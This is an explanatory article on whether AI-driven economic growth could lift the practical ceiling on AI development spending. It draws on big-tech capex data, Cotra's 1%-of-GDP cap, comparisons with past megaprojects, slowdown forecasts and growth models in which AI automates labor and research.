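# Whether AI-driven economic growth could remove the practical limit on spending for AI development

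## What a ceiling on AI spending would mean

AI development spending is the money that companies, investors and governments put into the computers, research, data and staff needed to build AI systems. It has grown much faster than the economies that supply it. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, the five American companies that account for most spending on AI data centers, spent $155 billion on long-lived assets of all kinds in 2022. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the forecast for 2026 at about $755 billion, nearly five times as much. US output rose by a little under a quarter over the same four years.

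AI spending cannot grow faster than the whole economy for ever, so eventually either its growth must slow or the economy's must speed up. Forecasts of AI progress depend on which of these forecasters expect, because larger AI systems need more computing capacity, which costs more. Some researchers think that spending will level off at a small share of output. Others argue that AI will make the economy grow faster, which would keep raising the limit. Sceptics agree that AI will add to growth, but expect it to add too little, or too late, to raise the limit much.

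The argument for a rising limit depends on an economic feedback loop, in which better AI raises output or revenue, and the extra money pays for more computing capacity and research, which improve AI further. In a software feedback loop, by contrast, better AI finds better algorithms, which improve AI without extra hardware, so the loop could in principle continue even if spending did not grow.

### Output, investment and compute

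Output is the value of all goods and services an economy produces in a year. It is usually measured by gross domestic product (GDP) for a country and gross world product for the world. Statisticians report output in nominal terms, at the prices of the day, and in real terms, after removing inflation. The difference matters when spending figures are nominal, as they are in company accounts. *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), a release from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, put US growth in that quarter at an annual rate of 4.3% in real terms and 6.2% in nominal terms.

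In the national accounts, investment means spending on newly made things that will be useful for years, such as buildings, machines and software. Buying shares in a chipmaker does not count, because it only changes who owns the company. Capital is the stock of such things. Investment adds to the stock, while wear and obsolescence reduce it, quickly in the case of AI hardware. About 65% of Alphabet's technical investment in the third quarter of 2026 went to servers and networking equipment, which the company assigns a useful life of six years. An owner of $600 billion worth of such equipment would have to spend about $100 billion a year to keep the stock from shrinking.

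Companies report their own investment as capital expenditure, or capex, which excludes salaries and electricity bills. Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train, run and experiment with AI systems. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), lists compute and talented staff as the two largest costs of an AI lab. Several labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, own no large data centers and rent most of their compute from cloud companies. The rent is a running cost for the lab, while the chips behind it appear in the cloud company's capex, so adding the two together counts the same machines twice.

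Explosive growth means output growing about ten times as fast as it does in today's advanced economies. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) define it as real gross world product in a given year exceeding 130% of its highest value in any earlier year. Using the highest earlier value excludes rebounds from a crash. At 30% annual growth, output doubles in about 2.6 years, compared with more than 23 years at 3%.

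### Limits on dollars, on the share and on what the dollars buy

A ceiling on AI spending can mean different things. A limit in dollars is the most that a company or industry can spend in a year, given its earnings, its credit and its investors' patience. This limit changes with the size of the economy. The $755 billion forecast for 2026 is 2.4% of US output, but it would have been 3% of the smaller output of 2022.

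A limit on AI's share of output is the largest percentage that a society will spend on AI when it also wants housing, health care, defense and everything else. If the share stayed at 5%, for example, spending in dollars could still rise every year, but only as fast as output.

AI spending can buy compute only as fast as chips, power and buildings can be supplied, and new capacity for each takes time to build. When orders outrun supply, prices rise and the same sum buys less. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, finds that this has begun, with prices climbing in sectors that supply data centers directly, such as memory chips. Late deliveries can also reduce spending itself. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of the big cloud companies' accounts, Microsoft cut its expected capex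 for the year by $5 billion in October 2026 because outside suppliers were slow to deliver capacity. Efficiency gains can also increase the amount of AI each dollar buys. In the same round of results, Meta told investors that it expected to make its Muse model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

One equation connects the dollars to the share:

**AI spending = spending share × output**

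The equation is true by definition because the spending share is AI spending divided by output. Spending can therefore grow faster than output only if the share rises, and the share's growth factor is the growth factor of spending divided by that of output. Between 2022 and 2026, five-firm capex grew by a factor of 4.9 and US output by a factor of 1.24, so the share grew by a factor of about 3.9. Nearly all of the boom so far has come from this rising share rather than from economic growth.

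The share of output spent on AI cannot rise forever, because the world cannot spend more than it produces. A single country can do so for a while by importing the difference and borrowing to pay for it, but not permanently. Once the share stops rising, at whatever level, AI spending can keep growing only if output does, and no faster.

The equation does not show how the share and output affect each other. Treating them as independent would be a mistake, because the argument for a rising limit is that spending on AI increases output. Whether that effect is large and fast enough is an empirical question.

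A practical ceiling is the most that can be spent on AI development in a given period. Total output always sets an upper limit, but willingness to pay, finance or physical supply will usually stop spending at a lower level.

### Three meanings of "no ceiling"

The claim that growth could remove the ceiling can mean that spending will grow without limit. This is weaker than it sounds, because it would be true even if AI kept its 2.4% share of output and output grew by 3% a year. Spending would then double about every 23 years and eventually pass any given figure, setting aside the planet's physical limits. But that would be a drastic slowdown for an industry used to growing by half or more each year.

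A much stronger claim is that output, and spending with it, becomes infinite at a definite date. This is a property of certain equations. Ordinary exponential growth has a constant percentage rate. Superexponential growth has a percentage rate that itself keeps rising, and one form of it, hyperbolic growth, follows the rule

dY/dt ∝ Y^c, with c greater than 1,

where Y is output and dY/dt the speed at which it increases. Erdil and Besiroglu derive this rule from standard models of research-driven growth, on the assumption that AI can stand in for human labor. Take c = 2 and let output start out growing by 3% a year. The growth rate then rises in proportion to output. It is 6% when output has doubled and 30% when output is ten times its starting level, which takes 30 years. A little more than three years after that, the equation gives infinity.

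No real economy can produce infinite output, and economists who use such models do not think one can. The infinite value shows that the equation stops describing any real economy some time before that date. Accelerating growth also does not by itself imply infinite output. If the growth rate rose by one percentage point every year, it would eventually pass any given rate, but output would still be finite at every date.

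The meaning that matters for forecasting is more modest, namely that the limit is too far off to affect the forecast. A projection of AI spending to 2030 does not depend on a limit that spending could not reach before 2040. The same limit could determine the result of a projection that runs ten years longer, even if both projections assume the same things about the economy. This is also the only one of the three meanings that anyone could check against data within a few years.

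### Current spending

The distance to the limit depends on current spending. The best series comes from Wachter and Wachter, who took the five companies' capex from regulatory filings and earnings releases to infer how much growth the companies must expect. Their 2026 column, from June, combines company forecasts with an analyst estimate for Microsoft. Their 2027 column is their own estimate, since no company had issued formal guidance for that year. The October column adds later guidance collected by Fitzgerald and, for Oracle, the result for the fiscal year that ended in May 2026. All company figures are in billions of dollars.

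| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (June forecast) | 2026 (October update) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 56 | 105 |
| **Total** | **155** | **150** | **226** | **381** | **755** | **776–796** | **1,090** |
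| US GDP ($ trillion) | 25.5 | – | 29.2 | 30.5 | 31.5 | 31.5 | 32.4 |
| **Total as share of US GDP** | **0.6%** | – | **0.8%** | **1.2%** | **2.4%** | **2.5%** | **3.4%** |

The total was flat until 2023. It then grew by 51% and then by 69%, and the June forecast is for a further 98%. Investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5% of US GDP in the boom of the late 1990s. AI investment was just below that share in 2025 and is now well above it.

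The October update raises the 2026 total by 3% to 5% but barely changes its share of US output. Wachter and Wachter assumed that output would grow 3% in nominal terms, and nominal growth has lately been about twice that. If 2026 output were 6% above their 2025 figure, it would be about $32.3 trillion, and the share would be back at 2.4%.

Oracle is the hardest of the five to compare, partly because its fiscal year runs from June to May. It spent $55.7 billion in fiscal 2026, according to Stan (2026), *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more*, and more than half of its much larger fiscal 2027 budget falls in calendar 2026. The size of that budget also depends on whether it includes spending covered by customers' prepayments and differences in timing. In June the company's finance chief expected these to cover $20–25 billion, on top of a net cash outflow of $70 billion,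 according to a Chinese-language report, 钛媒体's *甲骨文CFO：预计2027财年资本净支出为700亿美元*. Oracle is also the only one of the five with a published date for the end of its surge. It told investors in October that its capex would peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028 and then fall, according to another Chinese-language report, 财联社's *甲骨文，大涨10%* (2026).

The others are still increasing their spending. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 and Alphabet expects a significant increase; Fitzgerald thinks the four largest spenders, excluding Oracle, are likely to reach a trillion dollars. Forecasts that cover more companies give larger totals. The research firm TrendForce, whose forecast appears in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, expects nine American and Chinese cloud companies to spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027. Even totals for "five companies"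 don't always cover the same five. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a 2026 total of $828 billion, which includes up to $88 billion from SpaceX, the owner of the AI developer xAI, and excludes Oracle.

The 2.4% is a convenient but rough measure, because it divides the worldwide spending of five companies by the output of one country. According to most of the estimates that Carpinelli and colleagues cite, only about half of the world's data center capacity is in the United States. US output is roughly a quarter of the world's, so the same spending would be about 0.6% of gross world product.

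The ratio also doesn't mean that 2.4% of American production goes into AI, because much of the money buys imported equipment. GDP counts what a country makes. When a US company buys a server from Taiwan, investment rises by the price of the server, but imports, which are subtracted from GDP, rise by the same amount, so GDP doesn't change. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's large model of the US economy and found that the buildout by itself had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, mainly because most of the equipment comes from abroad.

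Only part of the capex is for AI development. The totals include warehouses, delivery networks, offices and ordinary cloud services. If all $155 billion of the 2022 capex was for such things, and that amount has stayed constant since, about $600 billion remains for AI in 2026, or 1.9% of US output. Part of that pays for machines that run finished models for customers rather than build new ones. The five-firm series also omits researchers' salaries, training data and the spending of smaller builders. Among these, xAI and four specialist data center companies added about $38 billion in 2025. The overcounting and undercounting partly cancel, but nobody can say exactly how much, because the companies do not report AI separately from the rest of their business.

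### How long a yearly doubling could last

Suppose that AI spending starts at 2.4% of output and doubles every year, which is about what the five companies are doing in 2026. If output grows by 3% a year, AI's share of output is multiplied each year by 2 ÷ 1.03, or 1.94. That growth rate is close to the American average of 3.1% a year in real terms since 1947, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). If output grows by 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth, the share is multiplied each year by 2 ÷ 1.3, or 1.54.

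| Years from start | Share if output grows 3% a year | Share if output grows 30% a year | Share if output doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 9.0% | 5.7% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 17.6% | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| 4 | 34.1% | 13.4% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 66.2% | 20.7% | 2.4% |
| 6 | over 100% | 31.8% | 2.4% |
| 7 | over 100% | 49.0% | 2.4% |
| 8 | over 100% | 75.3% | 2.4% |
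| 9 | over 100% | over 100% | 2.4% |

The exact time to any given share is

years = ln(target share ÷ starting share) ÷ ln(growth factor of spending ÷ growth factor of output),

where ln is the natural logarithm. With 3% growth, AI spending equals the whole of output after about 5.6 years. With 30% growth it takes about 8.7 years. By then the economy is nearly ten times its original size, and AI has still swallowed all of it. Explosive growth at the usual threshold puts the limit off by three years on this trend and does not remove it. Only output that also doubles every year holds the share steady.

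A different starting point changes little. If spending is measured against world output, starting from 0.6%, the doubling could continue for about two years longer in the slow case and about three years longer in the fast one. But if output grows by 3% a year for three years and only then by 30% a year, spending reaches the limit after about seven years, and more than half of the delay from faster growth is lost.

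The growth rate of spending matters far more. A yearly doubling is the fastest growth in the series, and the Wachters' estimate for 2027 implies an increase of 44%. At 44% a year, spending would take about 11 years to equal all output if the economy grew by 3% a year, and about 36 years if it grew by 30%. If spending growth slowed to 30% a year, an economy growing at the same rate could sustain it indefinitely. Explosive economic growth would therefore barely delay the limit if spending kept doubling every year, but it would make the limit irrelevant for most forecasts if spending growth slowed to a rate that is still very fast.

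These figures assume AI spending could reach 100% of output, which no society would tolerate because people need food. US private fixed investment, which includes houses, factories, machines and software, is about 17% of output. If AI spending doubled every year, it would reach that level in three years with 3% economic growth and in about four and a half with 30%. Some estimates of AI spending are far lower. According to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share*, a Brookings paper puts US spending on AI infrastructure at an average of 3.63% of GDP through 2032. Spending that doubled yearly from 2.4% would pass that level within eight months. If the practical ceiling were lower, faster growth would delay reaching it by less time. Spending that doubled yearly would reach a ceiling of 10% of output in 2.2 years with 3% growth and in 3.3 years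 with 30%.

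## The view that spending stops at a small share of output

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known forecast with a spending cap. She assumed that nobody would pay more than 1% of the richest country's GDP for the computing behind a single training run, the process that produces an AI model. Forecasters who share this view expect AI spending to grow faster than the economy for some years and then at the same rate, because they think a society with many other wants will stop AI's share of output from rising while it is still small.

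### What past megaprojects cost

The main evidence is that the atomic bomb and the Moon landings took small shares of US output, even though both had the government's full backing and were driven by fear of a rival. According to Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*, the Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of US GDP in its peak year, and NASA took about 0.8% at the height of the Apollo program. The same shares today would be $122 billion and $244 billion a year.

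Other authors give different figures, partly because they measure different things. Cotra, quoted by Hadshar in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put the Manhattan Project at 1.7% of a year's GDP and Apollo at 3.6%. Those are totals over five and four years, so the yearly figures are about 0.3% and 0.9%. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, put the Manhattan Project at 1% of GDP a year, but the passage he cites puts the total for all three years at nearly 1% of one year's GDP. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, put Apollo at 2.2% of GDP a year, more than twice any of the other estimates. A range of 0.3% to 0.9% a year fits most of this evidence.

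The history of information technology also gives this view some support. *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth* (Martens, 2024) cites work by the economist William Nordhaus on phones, computers and telecommunication services. Their prices fell rapidly for two decades and people bought far more computing, but Nordhaus found no conclusive evidence that their shares of GDP had risen or fallen.

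Megaprojects are an imperfect guide to how much could be spent on AI, however. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each pursued one result and then ended, and neither earned revenue that could pay for a larger successor. The United States spent much more on nuclear weapons once the bomb worked. Carey's footnote puts that spending at about 4.5% of GDP for several years after the war, although the figures behind it support that share only for 1952. Private investment booms have also exceeded the megaprojects' share of GDP, as telecommunications did in the late 1990s. The two projects show how much a government will spend on an unproven technology, and an economy may spend much more on a profitable one.

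### Early estimates of when the money would run out

In 2018, OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest AI experiments had grown 300,000-fold in six years, doubling about every three and a half months. This growth made affordability a pressing question, but OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* noted that the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, "so absolute limits remain far away".

Carey calculated that the limits on spending were close. He estimated the cost of AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program and the largest experiment of the time, at about $10 million. Falling computing prices would offset part of the growth in compute, so the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. It would reach $20 billion, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, in about four years, and $200 billion, then 1% of US GDP, in five to six. Even if new hardware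 made computing a thousand times cheaper than expected, the trend could continue for only three or four more years. For it to last much beyond a decade, the economy would have to grow tenfold or more every year. Carey called this "a really extreme scenario" and thought that only massive gains from very powerful AI could bring it about.

Lohn and Musser, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, repeated the calculation in January 2022 using the prices that cloud companies charge for computing. If the 2018 trend continued, the largest training run would cost more than a year of the Apollo program by October 2024 and more than the entire US GDP by June 2026. If the compute that a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost would still pass US GDP by May 2027. They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, if it had not done so already.

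The trend in training compute had probably already broken. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend implied for the largest model at that date, and later analysis with more data put the doubling time at about six months. According to Martens, training a leading model cost nearly $200 million in late 2024. Carey's extrapolation put the cost at $200 billion by then, about a thousand times as much. Carey, Lohn and Musser were right that the trend could not last, but it broke when spending on a training run was still a tiny fraction of 1% of GDP, so its end is weak evidence about how high the ceiling is.

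### Cotra's cap of 1% of GDP

Cotra wanted to know when someone would build transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. In the AXRP podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she explained that she used the date when the necessary training run becomes affordable as a proxy. Her model compares the compute such a run would need with the compute the largest available budget could buy. Each year, the budget buys more compute as chips get cheaper, and better algorithms reduce the compute needed.

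Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025. She based her 2040 estimate on the resources of the largest technology companies. Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019, and a company worth about $1 trillion might borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for such a project. An AI company could therefore spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the whole project. Salaries, data and smaller experiments would bring the total to between two and ten times the cost of the final training run, so she estimated about $100 billion for the run itself. Growth from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years means doubling every 2.3 years, which Cotra rounded to two.

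The cap is based on the megaprojects, which suggested that a government could spend about 0.75% of GDP a year for four years. Cotra raised this to 1% a year for five years, or 5% of one year's GDP in total, reasoning that transformative AI would be worth more than a Moon landing. She assumed that the whole project would cost five times as much as its final training run, which leaves 1% of one year's GDP for the run.

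In her spreadsheet, the GDP of the richest country grows by 3% a year. If US GDP in 2025 is about $25 trillion at 2020 prices, her inputs imply the following path:

| Year | Cost of largest run if it doubles every two years ($ billion) | 1% of GDP ($ billion) | Uncapped cost as share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1 | 250 | 0.004% |
| 2030 | 6 | 290 | 0.02% |
| 2035 | 32 | 336 | 0.1% |
| 2040 | 181 | 389 | 0.5% |
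| 2045 | 1,024 | 452 | 2.3% |
| 2050 | 5,793 | 523 | 11% |

Spending reaches the cap in about 2042, or in 2047 if it doubles every 2.5 years, the rate Hadshar uses. Growth in spending slows somewhat earlier because the spreadsheet has spending approach the cap gradually. Once spending reaches the cap, nearly all further progress has to come from cheaper chips and better algorithms. If the price of compute halves every 2.5 years and the compute required for a given result halves every two, effective compute, which accounts for better algorithms, grows tenfold in 2.4 years before the cap and in 3.5 years after it.

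Without the cap, the largest run in 2050 could cost 11 times as much. With the cap, cheaper chips, better algorithms and 3% economic growth would make up that difference by late 2053, a delay of less than four years. This delay is small compared with the uncertainty about how much compute transformative AI needs, for which Cotra considered estimates from about 10^24 to 10^41 operations. The delay is longer for runs that would otherwise become affordable after 2050, so the cap matters most if transformative AI needs a very large amount of compute.

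Cotra's best guess was an 8% chance that the necessary compute would be affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The probability rises by almost two percentage points a year in the 2030s and 2040s, but by only about 0.6 points a year after that. The cap on spending explains part of this slowdown, as does her assumption that chips and algorithms would eventually stop improving.

How fast spending approaches the cap can matter more than the cap itself. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a group of superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, about the cost of future AI experiments. Their median answers implied that the largest run in 2024 would cost $35 million and that spending would double only every 8.4 years. When Hadshar put these and their other answers into Cotra's model, the chance of affordability by 2050 fell from 46% to 20%, and the doubling time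 of spending was the biggest single reason.

Cotra's forecast has so far been more accurate than the superforecasters'. They projected that the largest run would cost about $300 million in 2050, but the actual cost had already reached two thirds of that in late 2024. If it then kept growing about 2.5-fold a year, the rate Martens cites for 2016 to 2023, it was near $500 million in late 2025. That would make Cotra's $1 billion about double the actual cost, or somewhat more than double if one counts only compute, as she did.

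### Why GDP, and what a rational firm would pay

A reader of Cotra's report objected that the companies building AI sell to the whole world, so the cap should depend on world output, which is about four times the national GDP she used. If spending doubled every two years, the higher cap would let it grow for about four more years. Cotra answered that she had considered world output but would have paired it with a smaller percentage, because people coordinate less well across the world than within a nation. She chose national GDP because it offered more points of comparison, though she was quite uncertain about the choice.

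In the same reply she described another method, which does not use megaprojects. One could estimate what a rational firm should be willing to invest from how much value a transformative model would create for the world, how much of that value the developer would keep as profit, and how large the developer would be by then. The reader suspected that firms might spend more than that, out of altruism or curiosity. Cotra thought they were more likely to spend less, because the profits could be unprecedented and a firm might be unable to raise enough capital.

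This method could give a much higher ceiling. World output is now about $125 trillion a year. If a model raised it by 10% and its developer kept a tenth of the gain, the developer would earn about $1.25 trillion a year, or 4% of US GDP. A firm confident of such earnings could rationally pay several times Cotra's cap for the training run. The cap is therefore best read as a guess about how confident investors will be, and how much they can raise, before anyone has seen the profits.

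Cotra's cap of 1% of GDP applies to the cost of one training run, so total AI investment above that share does not refute it. A run at her limit would cost about $315 billion today, while Amazon, the largest investor, expects to spend $220 billion in 2026 on everything it builds. The boom does refute the looser idea that AI as a whole cannot take a larger share of GDP than a great government project. Five private companies are already putting about 1.9% of US GDP into AI, more than twice the Apollo program's share at its peak.

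The assumption of 3% growth is easier to challenge. It implies that AI systems just short of transformative will not noticeably speed up the economy. If they do, 1% of GDP will be a larger sum than Cotra allowed for. At least one participant in the 2022 tournament made this argument and forecast extremely high spending on the largest project because explosive AI-driven growth could pay for it.

### Ceilings that depend on the payoff

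Later versions of the view rely less on historical shares and more on whether AI earns back its cost. Bertin Martens of Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, extrapolated the growth in training costs to $60 billion for a single model in 2030 and nearly $6 trillion in 2035. He estimated that infrastructure would cost more, at $2.5 trillion in 2030 and $250 trillion in 2035 if five large firms each built their own. He gave these totals as 7% and 160% of world GDP. The 7% is a mistake, because on his own figures $2.5 trillion is 7% of world investment in 2030 but less than 2% of world GDP. The 160% is correct, and it means the trend would become impossible well before 2035.

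Martens estimated how much growth would pay for such investment by supposing that digital firms make up a tenth of the economy and invest $1 trillion in AI. Productivity in the other nine tenths then rises by 3%, twice the usual yearly rate, which raises total output by 2.7%. If the digital firms keep half of the gain, they recover their $1 trillion only if the economy is about $74 trillion, roughly the size of all the advanced economies together. Martens therefore called $1 trillion a credible "choke-point", beyond which AI would have to raise productivity by more than 3%. The Wachters estimate that the five largest American builders will pass that sum in 2027.

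This test is strict because it counts only one year of the gain. Higher productivity usually lasts, and if the gain lasted three years, a rise of 1% would be enough. The test is less strict if firms must replace their equipment often. Martens cites an estimate that AI chips lose all their value in eight and a half months as better ones appear. If so, firms would have to spend most of the $1 trillion again every year. Alphabet's accounts assume that the chips take six years to lose their value.

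Martens also doubted that profit alone would determine how much is spent. No big technology company wants to be the first to cut back, since investors punish any sign of it, and the United States and China treat AI as an arms race. These pressures could keep spending above the break-even level for a while. But somebody still has to provide the money, and Martens thought that if costs kept rising at the same rate, even double-digit productivity growth could only delay the point at which spending has to stop growing.

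In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov (2025) estimated when growth in spending would slow, based on the cost of building a whole system for training a leading model. This is much higher than the cost of one training run because the same machines can be used for many runs. Such a system cost $4–5 billion in 2024, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, would cost $22–28 billion in 2026. If costs kept growing at this rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov thought "borderline plausible", and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought could not happen unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then.

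Without that success, funding would stop growing, and compute would increase only as fast as hardware got cheaper. Compute growth would drop from a factor of 3.55 a year to 1.4. The compute of the largest training systems was on course to grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. At the slower rate, another 2,000-fold increase would take until 2050.

Readers argued for both faster and slower growth than the estimate. One pointed out that in a slump chipmakers' profit margins would shrink and factories would keep adding capacity, so compute might still grow by a factor of about 1.55 a year. Nesov accepted a similar figure, reasoning that the largest companies would slowly get richer even with modest AI, and moved the date to 2045. Another reader feared a deeper slowdown, because chip companies with flat sales would also stop increasing their research, which would slow hardware improvement.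 A third expected no visible slowdown in AI progress until 2031 or 2032, because laboratories take time to make full use of their compute.

Nesov thinks the ceiling on spending depends on the size of AI's market. Judging by today's technology giants, a product that is mildly useful to everyone brings in around $100 billion a year. If AI gets much better, it will compete for part of the tens of trillions of dollars the world pays for labor each year. He did not particularly expect the slowdown, but he could not rule it out. The big companies' capital spending has shown no sign of it so far.

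### From slower spending to slower progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much later capable AI will arrive if spending levels off. It measures capability by time horizon, a metric from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

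Their model has two parts. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by A, the efficiency of the algorithms:

Y = F(A × C)

The second describes how algorithms improve. Researchers find better ones by running experiments, which use an amount of compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how strongly extra experiments speed up progress, and β how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. When training and experiments both take fixed shares of a developer's research compute, the two parts combine into

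growth rate of Y = e × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute,

where e is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute, the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Research compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which in this model means that e stayed constant. If it remains constant, halving the growth of compute will halve the growth of the time horizon.

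To test this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share nearly the same algorithms. The points lay close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, as they would if e were constant. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the groups, and 95% after correcting for models trained on too little or too much data for their size. But there were only 30 data points, and the line flattened a little at the top.

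The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, which stay close to the past trend until about 2028 and then slow down. With this slowdown, AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the past trend. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If the flattening in the data is real, the delays would be longer, and week-long tasks at 50% reliability would arrive seven years late rather than two.

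The forecast does not depend on any particular share of GDP, because OpenAI's projected slowdown is enough to produce the delay. This makes the result more useful than one that needs a hard ceiling. The forecast also assumes that only compute limits research on algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues relaxed this assumption by adding human researchers to the model, and found that halving compute growth would still cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45%. They did not include AI systems doing the research, which excludes a software feedback loop, and they state that the model holds only until such a loop begins.

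METR's newer measurements raise the question of whether AI progress has sped up. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and doubling every seven months would have brought them to about seven hours by November 2026. The best public models reached up to 27 hours. METR used new and harder tasks, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large. If the recent pace held, models would reach a working month of about 167 hours in September 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown starts.

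In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, time horizons can double twice as fast only if research compute also grows about twice as fast. The five companies' capex growth rose from 69% in 2025 to a forecast 98% in 2026, but on the model's logarithmic scale that is an increase of only about 30%. Capex is, however, a poor proxy for laboratories' research compute. The rest of the gap could be explained by AI systems that help to improve algorithms, a one-off advance in training methods, or a shift of existing compute from serving customers to research. If AI's contribution to research is the main cause, a ceiling on spending would delay AI that can do month-long tasks by much less than four years.

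## The view that AI-driven growth keeps raising the limit

Cotra's cap on spending rises by 3% a year because her spreadsheet fixes the economy's growth in advance. Other researchers expect AI to speed up that growth, which would raise the cap faster. The most developed version of their argument is the growth model of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*

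*When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a January draft, starts from the same trend that led others to predict a slowdown. It reports that the full cost of building a leading AI model has grown about tenfold every two years, and that on this trend a single model would cost more than 1% of US GDP in 2028. It describes such growth as unlikely to continue "unless AI progress itself can raise total output". The 2028 date is somewhat early. One percent of GDP will be more than $300 billion that year, but Nesov, one of the draft's sources, put the cost of a 2028 training system at $140 billion. On his trend, the cost would reach 1% of GDP about a year later, which makes little difference to the argument.

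### How money could buy labor

The argument begins with AI doing work that people now do. As long as people do most of the work, investment runs into diminishing returns because there are too few people to work with the new machines. In the standard model, if capital earns a third of all income, doubling the number of machines and buildings without adding workers raises output by only about 26%.

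Money cannot easily fix that shortage, because getting richer no longer leads a country to produce more people, as it did for most of history. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argued that growth accelerated over the last 10,000 years because labor, capital and technology could all build up together. Better farming fed more people, who then had more ideas for improving farming. The world's population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion. Families in richer countries then began to have fewer children, so more output no longer led to more labor. Output per person in the leading economies has since grown at a roughly constant rate for about 150 years.

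AI labor would restore the link between output and the supply of labor. An AI worker is software running on chips, and anyone with money can buy more chips, so extra output can pay for extra labor, which produces more output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that machines can do every job. Each machine produces goods worth half its own price per year, owners reinvest 40% of output in new machines, and a tenth of the machines wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows by 10% a year (0.4 × 0.5 − 0.1), and output grows with it, without new inventions or additional human workers. If inventors double what each machine produces, growth rises to 30%.

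The last step in the argument concerns researchers. New ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so an economy needs more and more researchers to keep improving at the same rate. The number of human researchers cannot grow fast enough to make economic growth accelerate, but the number of AI researchers might. Trammell and Korinek (2023) estimate in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that if AI software matched the brain in ability and efficiency, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and the capacity of the chips in use has been doubling every ten months.

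### Machines that copy themselves and machines that improve themselves

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) adds AI to the standard economics of growth by dividing research into many tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. If machines take over a share of the tasks and then stop, and the remaining tasks are indispensable, output gets a one-time boost but its long-run growth rate stays the same. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on ever fewer tasks, and growth settles at a higher rate. If machines take over every task in the production of goods while technology keeps improving, the growth rate rises without limit. Whether automation accelerates growth therefore depends on how much work machines take over and whether they keep taking over more.

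Trammell and Korinek separate two effects. AI that automates production lets machines copy themselves, as in the example above. AI that automates research lets machines improve themselves. They describe research with the same kind of rule that Whitfill and colleagues use for algorithms:

growth rate of technology ∝ A^(−β) × (researchers)^λ

Here A is the level of technology, β is again how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ is the effect of extra research. Technology eventually grows λ/β times as fast as research effort. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of about a third for this ratio in the economy as a whole, so sustaining 1% growth in technology takes about 3% growth in research effort.

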